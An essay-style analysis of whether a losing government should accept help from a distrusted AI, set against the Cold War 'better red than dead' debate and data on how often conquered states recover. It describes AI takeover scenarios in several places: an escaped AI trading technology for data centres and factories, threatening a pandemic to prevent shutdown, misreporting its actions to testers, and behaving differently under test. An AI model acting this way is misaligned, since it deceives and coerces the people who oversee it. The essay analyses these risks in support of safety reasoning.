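# Recoverable defeat by a human rival and irreversible empowerment of a misaligned AI

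## The choice between defeat and help from a distrusted AI

A government losing a war, or a faction losing a domestic power struggle, may some day be able to get help from an AI system whose aims it distrusts. One argument for refusing is that people usually survive defeat by other people and can later reverse it, while power that passes to a misaligned AI may be impossible to recover. The argument draws on AI safety research and the ethics of choosing between evils, and it has a precursor in the Cold War dispute behind the slogan "Better dead than Red".

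Suppose a country is in the third year of a war with a stronger neighbour. Its army is retreating, and the general staff expects the capital to fall within six months. The cabinet must decide whether to accept an AI system's offer to plan the country's campaigns and design weapons. In return, the system asks for a large data centre, access to military communications and control over several factories. The plans it has shown so far are excellent, but the engineers who tested it caught it giving false accounts of its actions, and they suspect it has hidden aims.

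The fictional country's bargain resembles one that the researcher Carl Shulman described to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast episode. In his scenario, an AI system that has escaped its developers' control approaches lagging or shunned states, such as North Korea, and offers technology in exchange for labour and infrastructure to build robots or server farms. The government can check the benefits of some of the technology at once, and the AI can add that another government may accept if this one declines. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that the AI would have arguments to offer, including that treating its partners well afterwards would require little sacrifice.

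Shulman's historical parallel is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the fighters who brought down the Aztec empire were local people with grievances against it, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated those allies too. The parallel is a good warning about accepting help. But it also slightly weakens the case for refusing, because the Spaniards were human, and neither the Aztec state nor the states of its local enemies ever regained independence.

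Losing makes such offers more attractive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote an earlier suggestion by Lukas Gloor that an escaped AI would do best to approach governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that war makes fast, autonomous military systems seem more valuable, which raises the risk that someone deploys a misaligned one. Military data would help such a system understand its situation better, command authority would give it more power to act, and looser supervision would let it pursue hidden objectives. The paper bases this argument on mechanisms and has no count of cases. It considers the argument strongest for fragile states in long conflicts, which is roughly the cabinet's position.

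### The basic terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train much of today's AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, and a capable system may earn the reward in a way they did not intend. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules to get reward. A deeper problem is that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so trainers mostly have to guess why a system behaves well. Leading systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. If the cabinet's engineers tested the system next month and found no problems, that would therefore be only weak evidence that it was safe. A misaligned system can do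 great harm without malice, simply by taking resources that people need.

In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That forecast covers the whole field, but the cabinet needs the probability that one particular system is misaligned, and that system has already given its testers false accounts.

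*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, which is a lower bar. The system in the running case need not be superintelligent when it makes its offer, but part of the worry is that its own data centre would help it become so.

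*Empowerment* means giving an AI system access, resources or authority that increase what it can do against human wishes. The data centre, the communications and the factories all qualify. Empowering an AI does not automatically disempower people, because, as *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) explains, the power to do things is different from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while everyone else becomes healthier. An AI's empowerment disempowers humanity only if something further happens, such as the system taking resources that people depend on or using its position to coerce them.

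In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Bales distinguishes several conditions that could result. Domination is subjection to illegitimate control, and incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes, which could happen even if people remained comfortable. Bales doubts the extreme versions because they require AI systems to become extremely powerful, the case for expecting that is speculative, and a system with narrow, short-term goals would have little reason to run civilisation. His doubts matter to the cabinet's decision because a misaligned helper with limited goals poses a different danger from one with unbounded ambitions.

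*Lock-in* means that one set of rulers or values stays in control for a very long time, with almost no chance of change. The rulers can be human or AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could help human regimes entrench themselves, partly because a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters far more easily than from human ones. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the events that are fairly likely within present lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. Both works come from the same research organisation, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be.

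The worst outcomes on either side can be classed as existential catastrophes. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe occurs if the threat comes true. Extinction is therefore only one form, as humanity could also survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach it in an irreparably flawed form, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. Bostrom mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as one conceivable route to permanent stagnation. By this definition, a human government could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

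### The argument for refusing

With these terms in place, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Defeat by a human rival is usually recoverable: the losing side, or its descendants, can regain self-government.
2. Empowering a misaligned AI may cause a loss from which there is no recovery.
3. An irreversible loss deserves special weight, more than an equally large loss that people can later repair.

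Therefore the losing side should refuse the AI's help.

The claim that defeated peoples usually recover is about frequency, so historical evidence can help test it, at least for wars fought without advanced AI. The claim that empowering a misaligned AI may be irreversible is true whether the probability is one in a million or one in two, but only the larger probability gives the cabinet much reason to accept the loss of its capital. Giving special weight to irreversibility also needs a justification, part of which is option value, the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it.

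Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if refusal reduces the danger. As Shulman pointed out to Patel, someone else may take the deal. If the AI makes the same offer to the neighbour's general staff and they accept, the cabinet loses the war and the AI still gets its data centre. Refusal protects most when the AI has few others to bargain with, or when other governments also refuse.

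Defeat would mainly harm the country's own citizens, while an AI takeover would harm everyone, including future generations and people in neutral states that had no say in the cabinet's decision. A cabinet that counts only its own citizens will therefore accept a higher risk of takeover before refusing the AI's help than one that counts the rest of humanity. Rendall and colleagues repeat a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. A government that expects foreign troops in its capital within months is even more tempted to accept such a risk.

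### Surviving, recovering and reversing

The argument for refusing the AI's help loses precision when it treats surviving a defeat as the same thing as being able to undo it. An outcome is *survivable* if all or most of the people live through it. It is *recoverable* if self-government can return. It is *reversible without ruin* if those who want to restore what was lost have the means to do so without ruining themselves.

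Suppose the cabinet refuses the AI's help and the country falls. The occupiers kill 100,000 people and rule for forty years, until their own state breaks up and the country regains its independence. The defeat is recoverable, since most people survive and self-government returns, but the deaths and the forty years under occupation are large, irreversible losses. Anyone who gives irreversible losses special weight has to give it to those deaths as well. If the occupiers single out a minority for extermination, the state's later recovery does nothing for that minority.

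An AI takeover can be survivable but not recoverable. Suppose the system keeps its promise and treats its former partners well. They live long, comfortable lives but never again decide anything that matters. The argument for refusing the AI's help depends most on this outcome. Someone who objects to AI takeover only because it might kill people has to compare the likely deaths from accepting help with those from refusing it, and a losing war already involves many deaths.

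An *irreversible outcome* is one that nobody who wants to undo it will have the means to undo without unbearable losses. In Shulman's scenario, an AI that can design a pandemic deters people from destroying its servers by threatening to kill most of the population. People could still bomb the buildings, but the AI's retaliation could cause unbearable losses, so the outcome counts as irreversible. A human conqueror with a nuclear arsenal could put an occupied people in a similar position.

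### Four possible situations

Neither choice has a certain outcome. The country may refuse the AI's help and still win, or at least hold out until the neighbour tires of the war. It may also accept the help and still lose. The AI may turn out to be trustworthy, and the false accounts to have been errors. Or it may be misaligned but too weak, or too modest in its goals, to take over.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the country has a 30 percent chance of avoiding defeat if the cabinet refuses the AI's help and an 80 percent chance if it accepts. Accepting then lowers the risk of defeat by 50 percentage points. Suppose also that the AI has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would have a 50 percent chance of taking power permanently. Accepting then adds a 10 percent risk of permanent loss. Whether the lower risk of a probably recoverable defeat justifies this added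 risk depends on how bad each outcome would be, which the three premises do not specify.

The cabinet could also accept limited help. It could use the AI's campaign plans without giving it control of the factories, or require officers to approve every order. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that such requirements may preserve humans' ability to override a system. It also warns that in many conflicts AI systems might plausibly replace people in ways that weaken institutional oversight and remove humans from decision-making.

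For the plain choice between accepting and refusing, the answer turns on two facts that the cabinet does not know.

| | The helping AI is trustworthy | The helping AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot make its rule permanent | Refusing risks a recoverable defeat that the country could safely have avoided. Favours accepting. | Refusing risks a recoverable defeat; accepting risks a permanent loss. Favours refusing. |
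| The rival can make its rule permanent | Refusing risks a permanent defeat that the AI could have helped to prevent. Strongly favours accepting. | Either choice may end in a permanent loss. Depends on which loss is likelier and which is worse. |

Refusing the AI's help has a clear advantage only if the AI is misaligned and the rival's rule would be temporary. If the rival could rule forever, either choice risks an irreversible outcome, so irreversibility is no longer a reason to refuse. A person who thinks permanent human tyranny would be worse than rule by a misaligned AI might accept the help even while expecting the AI to betray them.

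A trustworthy AI also has to be more than obedient. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that humans in control of an AGI would hold an unparalleled concentration of power, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with it. An AI that obeyed the cabinet could save the country from defeat but also make it impossible for citizens to ever remove that cabinet.

The two unknowns are also related. A rival that could make its victory permanent would probably be able to do so because its own advanced AI had given it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals. That AI might be misaligned too. The cabinet could then refuse help from its own distrusted AI, surrender to the human rival, and end up under the control of the rival's AI along with its conquerors.

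## The Cold War argument over communist rule and nuclear war

During the Cold War, Western writers debated a choice like the cabinet's: whether it would be worse to live under Soviet rule or to fight a nuclear war that might kill everyone. Much like someone who would refuse the AI's help, those who preferred Soviet rule reasoned that a nation can outlive tyranny but nobody recovers from extinction. Their opponents gave several replies. Some of them fail, and at least one applies more strongly to AI than it did to communism.

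### Where the slogan came from

"Better red than dead" summed up the case for preferring Soviet rule to nuclear war, and "better dead than red" was the retort. A popular story says the retort came from a German phrase, "lieber tot als rot", coined by the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. According to Word Histories' *'better red than dead'*, the Oxford English Dictionary found no evidence that the German phrase is older than the English one.

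"Better red than dead" has a firmer link to Germany. The earliest political use that Word Histories found is in an Ohio newspaper, the Akron Beacon Journal, on 7 July 1958. The paper reported that the socialists in a West German state election, which had become a test of the chancellor's nuclear arms policy, had campaigned along lines "sometimes described" by that phrase. This wording suggests that the phrase was already in use, perhaps among the socialists' critics. Two days earlier, an Iowa newspaper had used the same words as the heading for a letter to the advice column "Dear Abby" about a parakeet with lipstick on its head, probably as a play on the slogan.

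"Better dead than red" appeared in print as early as 1930, when The Nation, an American magazine, sarcastically proposed it as an epitaph for workers who starved to death. The next example that Word Histories found dates from September 1959, when a woman used it at a Chicago rally against a visit by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

Many people credit the slogan "better red than dead" to Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, but he denied inventing it. In his 1961 book *Has Man a Future?* he attributed it to West German "friends of peace". In a December 1961 letter, summarised in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 30611* (2014), he blamed the American journalists Joseph and Stewart Alsop for attaching it to him in a 1955 article, though the archive's note suggests he may have misremembered the date. He also rejected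 the choice the slogan poses, writing that the real alternatives were to go along with the drift to war or to fight the intolerance, impotence and apathy behind it.

### Russell's earlier support for threatening war

Ten years earlier, Russell had held a very different position. Between 1945 and 1949 he proposed at least twelve times that the West should pressure the Soviet Union into accepting international control of nuclear weapons, according to *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric before and after Stalin's Death* (Hayhurst, 1991). In a private letter of May 1948, he predicted that after a Soviet invasion of Western Europe almost the whole educated population would go to labour camps in Siberia. He added that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. He later called his proposal "the worst thing" he had ever said.

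Scholars still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* argues that he did not, because he wanted to make the Soviet Union back down with a conditional threat and never called for an immediate attack. The distinction is real but fairly small. In October 1945 Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused to join an international confederation after time to reflect, the conditions for a justifiable war would exist and a pretext would be easy to find. Anyone who makes such a threat has to expect that they may need to carry it out, especially when it demands that a great power give up part of its sovereignty.

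Russell said he changed his mind because the weapons had changed. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes his 1959 book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, where he wrote that he had favoured threatening war to prevent a later war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster. While only the United States had atomic bombs, a war would have been terrible, but humanity would have survived it. By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. According to an Associated Press report from that February, reprinted in the International Socialist Review (1958), Russell gave humanity an even chance of existing forty years later.

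So Russell may have ranked the outcomes in the same order throughout, and turned against war only when the likely harm from it grew. But his writings of the early 1950s fit this explanation badly. Hayhurst points out that in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, Russell was still promising to resist the spread of Soviet tyranny to the West "at almost any cost".

### The exchange with Sidney Hook

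Sidney Hook was an American philosopher and former Marxist who had become a prominent anti-communist. He opened the dispute on 7 April 1958 with his article "Foreign Policy for Survival" in The New Leader, an anti-communist magazine of the American left. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004) shows that S. M. Levitas of the magazine sent it to Russell three days later. The magazine printed Russell's reply, dated 18 April, on 26 May with a rejoinder by Hook. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004) lists the July round, which consisted of Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

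In 1958, Russell wrote that if the only alternatives left were communist domination and the extinction of humanity, communist domination would be the lesser evil. He did not think these were the only alternatives. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* explains that he believed in a third possibility, a popular movement for disarmament and the abolition of war, and that critics who ignored it made him look like an advocate of surrender.

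The crucial question for applying the dispute to AI is whether communist rule would last. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled telling Hook that nobody knows the future, and that it may be immensely better than the past so long as humanity survives. He gave the example of the Mongol Empire, where he said Genghis Khan's horrible rule gave way within a generation to Kublai Khan's admirable rule. He admitted that Hook could have produced plenty of opposing examples and that his own was "not a logical argument", but he thought most people would find it convincing.

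By this account, Russell claimed that communist rule might improve, and that any improvement depended on survival. He never claimed that communist rule would end, and the Mongol example is evidence against that stronger claim. Kublai, Genghis's grandson, completed the Mongol conquest of China. The conquered peoples got a better ruler from the same dynasty but had not regained self-government, so they had not yet recovered under the definition of recoverable defeat.

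In his autobiography, which appeared about ten years after the exchange, Russell wrote that Hook thought Soviet rule of the world so dreadful that it would be better for humanity to cease to exist. This may be unfair to Hook, who described the choice quite differently, at least in 1962.

George Kennan, the American diplomat who had shaped the policy of containing the Soviet Union, accepted limited wars for limited aims but held that a Christian must refuse to take part in a thermonuclear one. He answered the objection that refusal could mean defeat by saying that he doubted whether victory and defeat had much meaning in a modern war between great countries, and that "the defeat is war itself". He thought that some acts were forbidden whatever followed from refusing them, so his view did not depend on communist rule being temporary.

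Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, took the opposite side in a BBC discussion with Russell. In a passage of his autobiography reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell says she told him that she would prefer the destruction of the human race to its succumbing to communism. He says he was so shocked that he thought he had misheard, until he read her remarks in the next morning's papers. Because this is her opponent's paraphrase, it is better evidence of which side she took than of her exact reasons or how she qualified her view.

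### Tyrannies end, but extinction does not

In his 1954 book *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell had given a more concrete reason for expecting Soviet rule to fail. According to the blog Reading Russell's summary of the chapter, *Human Society in Ethics and Politics, Part Two, Chapter VIII* (2010), he doubted that a victorious Soviet Union could turn the United States and Western Europe into quiet client states like those of Eastern Europe, because it would have to hold down a very large and bitterly hostile population by force. Unlike a general appeal to hope, this is a claim about the limits of coercion that evidence can support or weaken.

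Hook gave the best answer to it in *The Cold War and the West* (Arendt, Hook and colleagues, 1962), a symposium published in the American magazine Partisan Review. He gave three reasons why people under a communist world government could not repeat what the resistance to Hitler had done. First, the anti-Nazi resistance had depended on countries that were still free or still hostile to Hitler, and no such countries would be left. Second, communist dictatorships organise their own underground movements to destroy the genuine ones. Third, a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance movement or face immediate destruction. Hook expected that people would then turn the case for disarming into a case for giving up the resisters, and that neighbours would ask the resisters to surrender for the sake of the women and children.

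The Soviet collapse does not refute this argument about world rule, because powerful rival states existed outside the Soviet bloc the whole time. But Hook himself pointed to a weakness in the argument at the end of his essay, where he wrote that communist leaders were unsure of the loyalty of their own people and even less sure of the nations they held captive. If so, the officers in charge of the nuclear monopoly might also be disloyal. A government that needs people to guard its prisons and fire its missiles can lose power when those people stop obeying, and destroying a city would not make them obey again.

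If Hook was nevertheless right that communist world rule would have been permanent, both outcomes would have been irreversible, and "tyrannies end" would no longer have been a reason to choose one over the other. But it would not follow that they were equally bad, because people who are alive have options even under a regime that nobody expects to fall. In a passage elsewhere in *The Cold War and the West*, a writer who is probably the novelist Mary McCarthy argues that an ordinary person would choose a harsh life under communism over death in a nuclear war. The writer's reason is that a living person can agitate, go to Siberia for it and perhaps eventually die in front of a firing squad, and that death would at least have some meaning.

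Hook also valued keeping options open, but he thought this depended on political institutions. He wrote that the West had many injustices, but that people could correct them with enough courage and persistence as long as they could freely give or withhold their consent. In his view, people who survived but lost those institutions would also lose the means of correcting any other wrong.

### Lives that are worse than death

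A person can think that communist rule would be reversible and still prefer extinction to it, if life under it would be bad enough. Russell conceded in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* that the view that having no world at all is better than having a communist one was "difficult to refute by abstract argument". But he said that those who held this view should question their right to impose it on people who disagreed by inflicting the death penalty on all of them.

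Surrender is also an imposition, because it subjects people who would rather have fought, and their children, to a government none of them chose. But the two impositions are unequal. After a surrender, anyone who prefers death to subjection can still resist and risk being killed. Extinction leaves people who would have preferred subjection with no recourse, and it prevents later generations from existing.

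Hook pointed out that some in the other camp contradicted themselves. They held that survival was better than non-existence, whatever moral compromises it required, yet they also warned that the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead. This criticism works only against those who meant survival of any kind. A more careful opponent of nuclear war could say that life among radioactive ruins might be worse than death but that life under communist rule would not be. In effect, both camps agreed that some lives are not worth living but disagreed about which ones.

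Hook also compared the Soviet Union with Nazi Germany. He wrote that if people who died resisting Hitler could have foreseen the survivors giving in to another brutal despotism, they could fairly have asked why anyone expected them to die fighting evils that others found tolerable. The sociologist Dennis H. Wrong, another contributor to the symposium, thought that the older examples no longer applied. Wrong (1962) accepted that a people's willingness to fight to the death for its nation or civilisation had once been admirable. But he thought this judgment lost all meaning when the result would be certain mass death from a purely technological cause, possibly with no survivors. His argument seems right about extinction but less clearly right about smaller nuclear wars. Hook denied that a nuclear war had to destroy all life, and if many people survived, the dead could have died for something.

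### A false choice

Hook's main reply was that it was "patently absurd" to think the West could only choose between nuclear war and surrender, since the world was then living with neither. He thought the balance of terror might continue until the powers agreed on controlled disarmament, and he was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. Critics of Kennan had similarly argued that nobody yet faced a choice between surrender and the death of humanity, and that the task was to keep that choice from arising.

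Russell agreed that the choice was a false one. He and Hook each believed in a third option and accused the other of ignoring it, so much of their quarrel was about whether deterrence or a disarmament movement was more likely to work. Russell's even chance of survival over forty years corresponds to a constant risk of about 1.7 percent a year, while Hook thought the risk was close to zero as long as the West stayed resolute.

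Forty years passed without a nuclear war, which supports Hook's view, but only modestly. Humanity had a 50 percent chance of reaching 1998 if Russell's estimate was exactly right, and close to a 100 percent chance if Hook's was right. Survival was therefore at most twice as likely on Hook's view as on Russell's.

Anyone who relies on deterrence also has to consider whether fighting a nuclear war would be better than giving in. The threat to fight works only if the adversary thinks the threatener might really do it, and someone who might really do it needs some view on that question. Wrong noticed the practical version of this problem. He wrote that the West had to make the Soviet leaders believe its responses were at least unpredictable, but that it seemed able to do so only by making those responses really unpredictable.

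### Inviting coercion

Hook also objected to the effect of saying that surrender is acceptable. Some supporters of one-sided disarmament held that the West should disarm even if the Soviet Union refused controls, and even if universal communist rule resulted. Hook called this "criminal folly", because it would encourage the Soviet leaders to be unreasonable in negotiations and to overrun the free world. If they believed that the West would always back down, they could keep making demands. Russell had made the same argument in 1946, when he wrote that appeasement leads to ever greater demands until one seems intolerable and the appeaser suddenly reverses the policy. Many American politicians evidently found this argument persuasive. In 1958 Congress forbade the use of government funds for any study of a surrender by the United States.

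The objection is strong against announcing a policy of surrender but much weaker against Russell's ranking of the outcomes, because a person can believe that communist rule would be better than extinction and still favour keeping nuclear weapons. Wrong held roughly that combination of views. He thought that nothing at stake in the Cold War was worth a nuclear war, yet he wanted the West to keep enough weapons to kill millions of Russians in a single blow, which he judged would deter an attack even if the West's arsenal became smaller than the Soviet one. But a government with such views is bluffing, or half bluffing, and a bluff is hard to keep secret in a democracy with a free press.

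Hook added that surrender might not bring safety. Once China had nuclear weapons, it might be less patient with the Soviet Union than the West had been, and the West could end up "both Red and Dead". Wrong similarly argued that choosing "better red than dead" would probably mean accepting near-certain communist domination of the world in return for a few decades' relief from the danger of nuclear war, until divisions among the communist powers had fully developed. Some risk would remain unless people forgot how to build the bomb or a world government controlled all the nuclear weapons.

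How bad that bargain is depends on the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe. At Russell's 1.7 percent a year, removing the risk for thirty years would avoid about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. At an illustrative 0.2 percent a year, it would avoid about a 6 percent chance. Someone who accepted Russell's estimate might well take Wrong's bargain, but someone whose estimate was closer to Hook's would not.

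This objection is also in tension with Hook's claim that resistance would be hopeless. His third reason for that claim requires a single communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, whereas a war between communist powers requires at least two governments that have them. If the Soviet Union and China became enemies, subject peoples would again have a foreign power to turn to, which Hook said they would lack. So surrender could lead to permanent subjection under a united communist world or to renewed danger of war under a divided one, but not to both at once.

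### The slogan in the AI race

The slogan "better dead than Red" reappeared in 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security and AI by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They take the slogan to have meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate the double-digit risk of losing control that Rendall and colleagues mention. The danger they describe is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They think that starting such a process at full speed with present safeguards would probably lead to a loss of control.

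Their reading usefully changes the slogan's meaning. Roosevelt, as Russell reported her, compared two certain outcomes and preferred extinction. An official who gambles may instead think extinction would be far worse than defeat, but accept the gamble because extinction is only possible while defeat looks nearly certain.

A small calculation shows how much worse he can think it is. Let *p* be the added risk of losing control and *q* the amount by which the gamble lowers the chance of defeat. If he goes by expected losses, the gamble is worth taking only if

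*p* × (badness of losing control) < *q* × (badness of defeat).

Since *q* cannot be more than 1, an official who knowingly accepts a *p* of 10 percent must regard losing control as less than ten times as bad as losing to the rival. That is a remarkable belief if losing control could kill everyone. An official who has taken this gamble without believing this has either made a mistake or left most of the victims out of the calculation.

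Hendrycks and colleagues recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a test explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. A 10 percent risk is more than thirty thousand times higher than Compton's limit. The total risk also grows with the number of powers taking it, which is why the paper uses the phrase "global Russian roulette". If three rival powers each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be about 27 percent.

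The paper proposes its own version of Hook's third option, in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks close to giving its owner dominance, so that no state has to choose between losing and gambling. This may suit great powers that can reach each other's data centres, but it offers less to a cabinet that expects to lose its capital within six months and may be unable to sabotage an AI project.

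### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks down

Russell's objection about consent applies almost unchanged to the cabinet. Ministers who would rather see the whole world under a misaligned AI than their own country under the neighbour's rule should ask what right they have to impose that preference on everyone else. The coercion objection also applies, but its strength depends on timing. A government that announces in peacetime that it will never accept help from a distrusted AI, however badly a war goes, may encourage a stronger neighbour to attack. In the third year of a war, when the neighbour has already attacked, the same announcement can affect only the terms the neighbour offers and the behaviour of other possible aggressors.

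However, the cabinet largely lacks Hook's option of using deterrence to avoid both war and surrender. The West could do this by keeping its nuclear arsenal, because nuclear weapons can protect a country for decades without anyone firing them. The AI's campaign plans and weapon designs help a losing army only if the army uses them, and under the offer the AI would get its data centre and factories in advance. The cabinet might try to use the offer as a deterrent by threatening to accept it unless the neighbour stops. But to make the threat credible, the cabinet would have to prepare the data centre and the communications links, which would itself empower the AI.

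The word "dead" does not apply exactly to an AI takeover either, because a takeover might kill everyone or might leave people alive and powerless. If people survived, the argument about the ordinary person who prefers a harsh life to incineration would no longer favour human rule, since people under either ruler would be alive to agitate. The choice would then depend on whether agitation could ever succeed. Hook's reasons for thinking a communist world government would be permanent seem to fit an AI better than they fitted the Soviet Union. After a complete takeover, no free country would be left to help the resistance, and a ruler that did not depend on human guards and officers would not be threatened by their disloyalty.

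The deepest difference is that a nuclear weapon has no aims of its own. Survivors of a nuclear war would face hunger, radiation and ruined cities, but they could try to rebuild without the weapons opposing them. A misaligned AI that had taken power might well stop people from rebuilding if human self-government interfered with its aims. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this possibility when they write that the race could hand the final victory to the AIs themselves rather than to any state. The cabinet is considering using an AI to win the war, but that AI could take power itself.

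The AI system can also take part in the decision, which nuclear weapons could not do when Russell and Hook considered how long communist rule would last. The cabinet may well ask the system, as its most capable analyst, whether the neighbour's victory would be permanent, and the system gets the data centre if the answer is yes.

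## Estimating whether a defeated side would recover

The cabinet can make its own rough estimate of whether defeat would be permanent, without asking the AI system. Political scientists and geographers have counted how often conquered states came back and measured how long dictatorships lasted, and the cabinet can start from their figures. All of this evidence comes from rulers who had no advanced AI, so the estimate may need a large correction.

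### A yearly chance of recovery

The *recovery rate* is the chance per year that a defeated side regains self-government, given that it has not yet done so. If the rate is *r* in every year, then

chance of recovery within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If a defeated side has a 2 percent chance of recovering each year, the chance that it goes 80 years without recovering is 0.98 to the 80th power, or about 20 percent, so the chance that it recovers within 80 years is about 80 percent. The average wait would be 50 years. A minister who was 50 when the capital fell would have about a 45 percent chance of seeing self-government return by the age of 80.

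| Yearly recovery rate | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 2% | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| 5% | 64% | 87% | 98% |

Whether the defeated side's annual chance of recovery is 2 percent or 5 percent matters a lot to the people who live through the occupation. But a drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent matters more in judging whether the defeat is permanent, because at 0.1 percent the average wait for recovery is a thousand years.

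### States that disappeared and came back

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has done the best-known research on the disappearance of states, which researchers call "state death". *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines it as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to *State Death* (Fazal, 2008). Her earlier article counted 50 deaths, most of them violent, among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, according to *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on Knowt. This second-hand figure is consistent with the first, since many of today's states appeared long after 1816 and few of those have died.

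In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that states almost never died through conquest or occupation after 1945. A country that loses a war today may lose territory or its government but remain a state. However, Fazal also found that a state's power did little to protect it. States lying between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first.

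The most useful source for estimating the chance of recovery is *State Failure in the Twentieth Century*, in which the geographer Christopher lists 28 states that lost their independence during the century, 15 of which later regained it. Montenegro, which he lists as gone, became independent again in 2006, 88 years after it merged into what became Yugoslavia, so the total is now at least 16. Counts like this can understate recovery because states listed as gone may still regain their independence.

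Some of the 28 merged with a neighbour more or less willingly. The closest matches to the cabinet's situation are the 17 that Christopher attributes to colonial expansion or to annexation on ideological grounds, and 13 of those regained independence. The 17 spent a combined total of roughly 900 years without independence, counting each until it regained independence or until 2000. Thirteen recoveries in 900 years is a rate of about 1.4 percent a year, which would give a 68 percent chance of recovery within 80 years.

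The estimate is less reliable than it looks because the 13 recoveries came from only three upheavals. Korea, Ethiopia, Czechoslovakia and Albania recovered because the Axis powers lost the Second World War. Morocco and the Congo recovered when European empires left Africa, and seven Soviet republics became independent when the Soviet Union dissolved. If the Soviet Union had survived, the recovery rate would be much lower.

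The lengths of foreign rule follow the same pattern. Albania, Czechoslovakia and Ethiopia regained their independence within about six years, while the other ten states waited 40 to 69 years. When a conquest is part of a larger war, the conqueror may lose that war and leave quickly. Otherwise the conquered people may have to wait for an empire to collapse. This pattern doesn't apply to occupiers who intend to leave, such as the Allies, who occupied Japan in 1945 and restored its sovereignty in 1952.

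A state's return is also an imperfect measure of self-government. The Congo Free State, which Belgium annexed in 1908, had belonged personally to the Belgian king, so the Congolese had no self-government to lose. Albania spent four decades under a communist dictatorship after the Axis occupation ended. East Germany counts as a dead state even though its people had voted in a free election for parties that favoured unification.

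### How long dictatorships last

Moscow decided who governed Poland after 1945, but Poland formally kept its own foreign policy and a seat at the United Nations. Counts of state deaths therefore leave out this kind of subjection, and data on how long autocracies last cover it better.

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, including unwritten ones, that determine which group its leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition, Iran had one autocratic regime under its last two shahs and has had another under the clerics who took over in 1979. The median regime lasted 14 years. Monarchies were the most durable, with about 2 percent failing each year, compared with about 13 percent of military regimes.

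A median of 14 years corresponds to a constant failure rate of about 4.8 percent a year. But slightly more than half of the failures led to another autocracy, as happened in Iran. Counting only those that led to democracy leaves a rate of just under 2.4 percent a year. In the widely used Polity scores, a separate dataset that grades countries on how democratic their institutions are, the median unbroken stretch of autocracy is 28 years, which also corresponds to about 2.4 percent a year.

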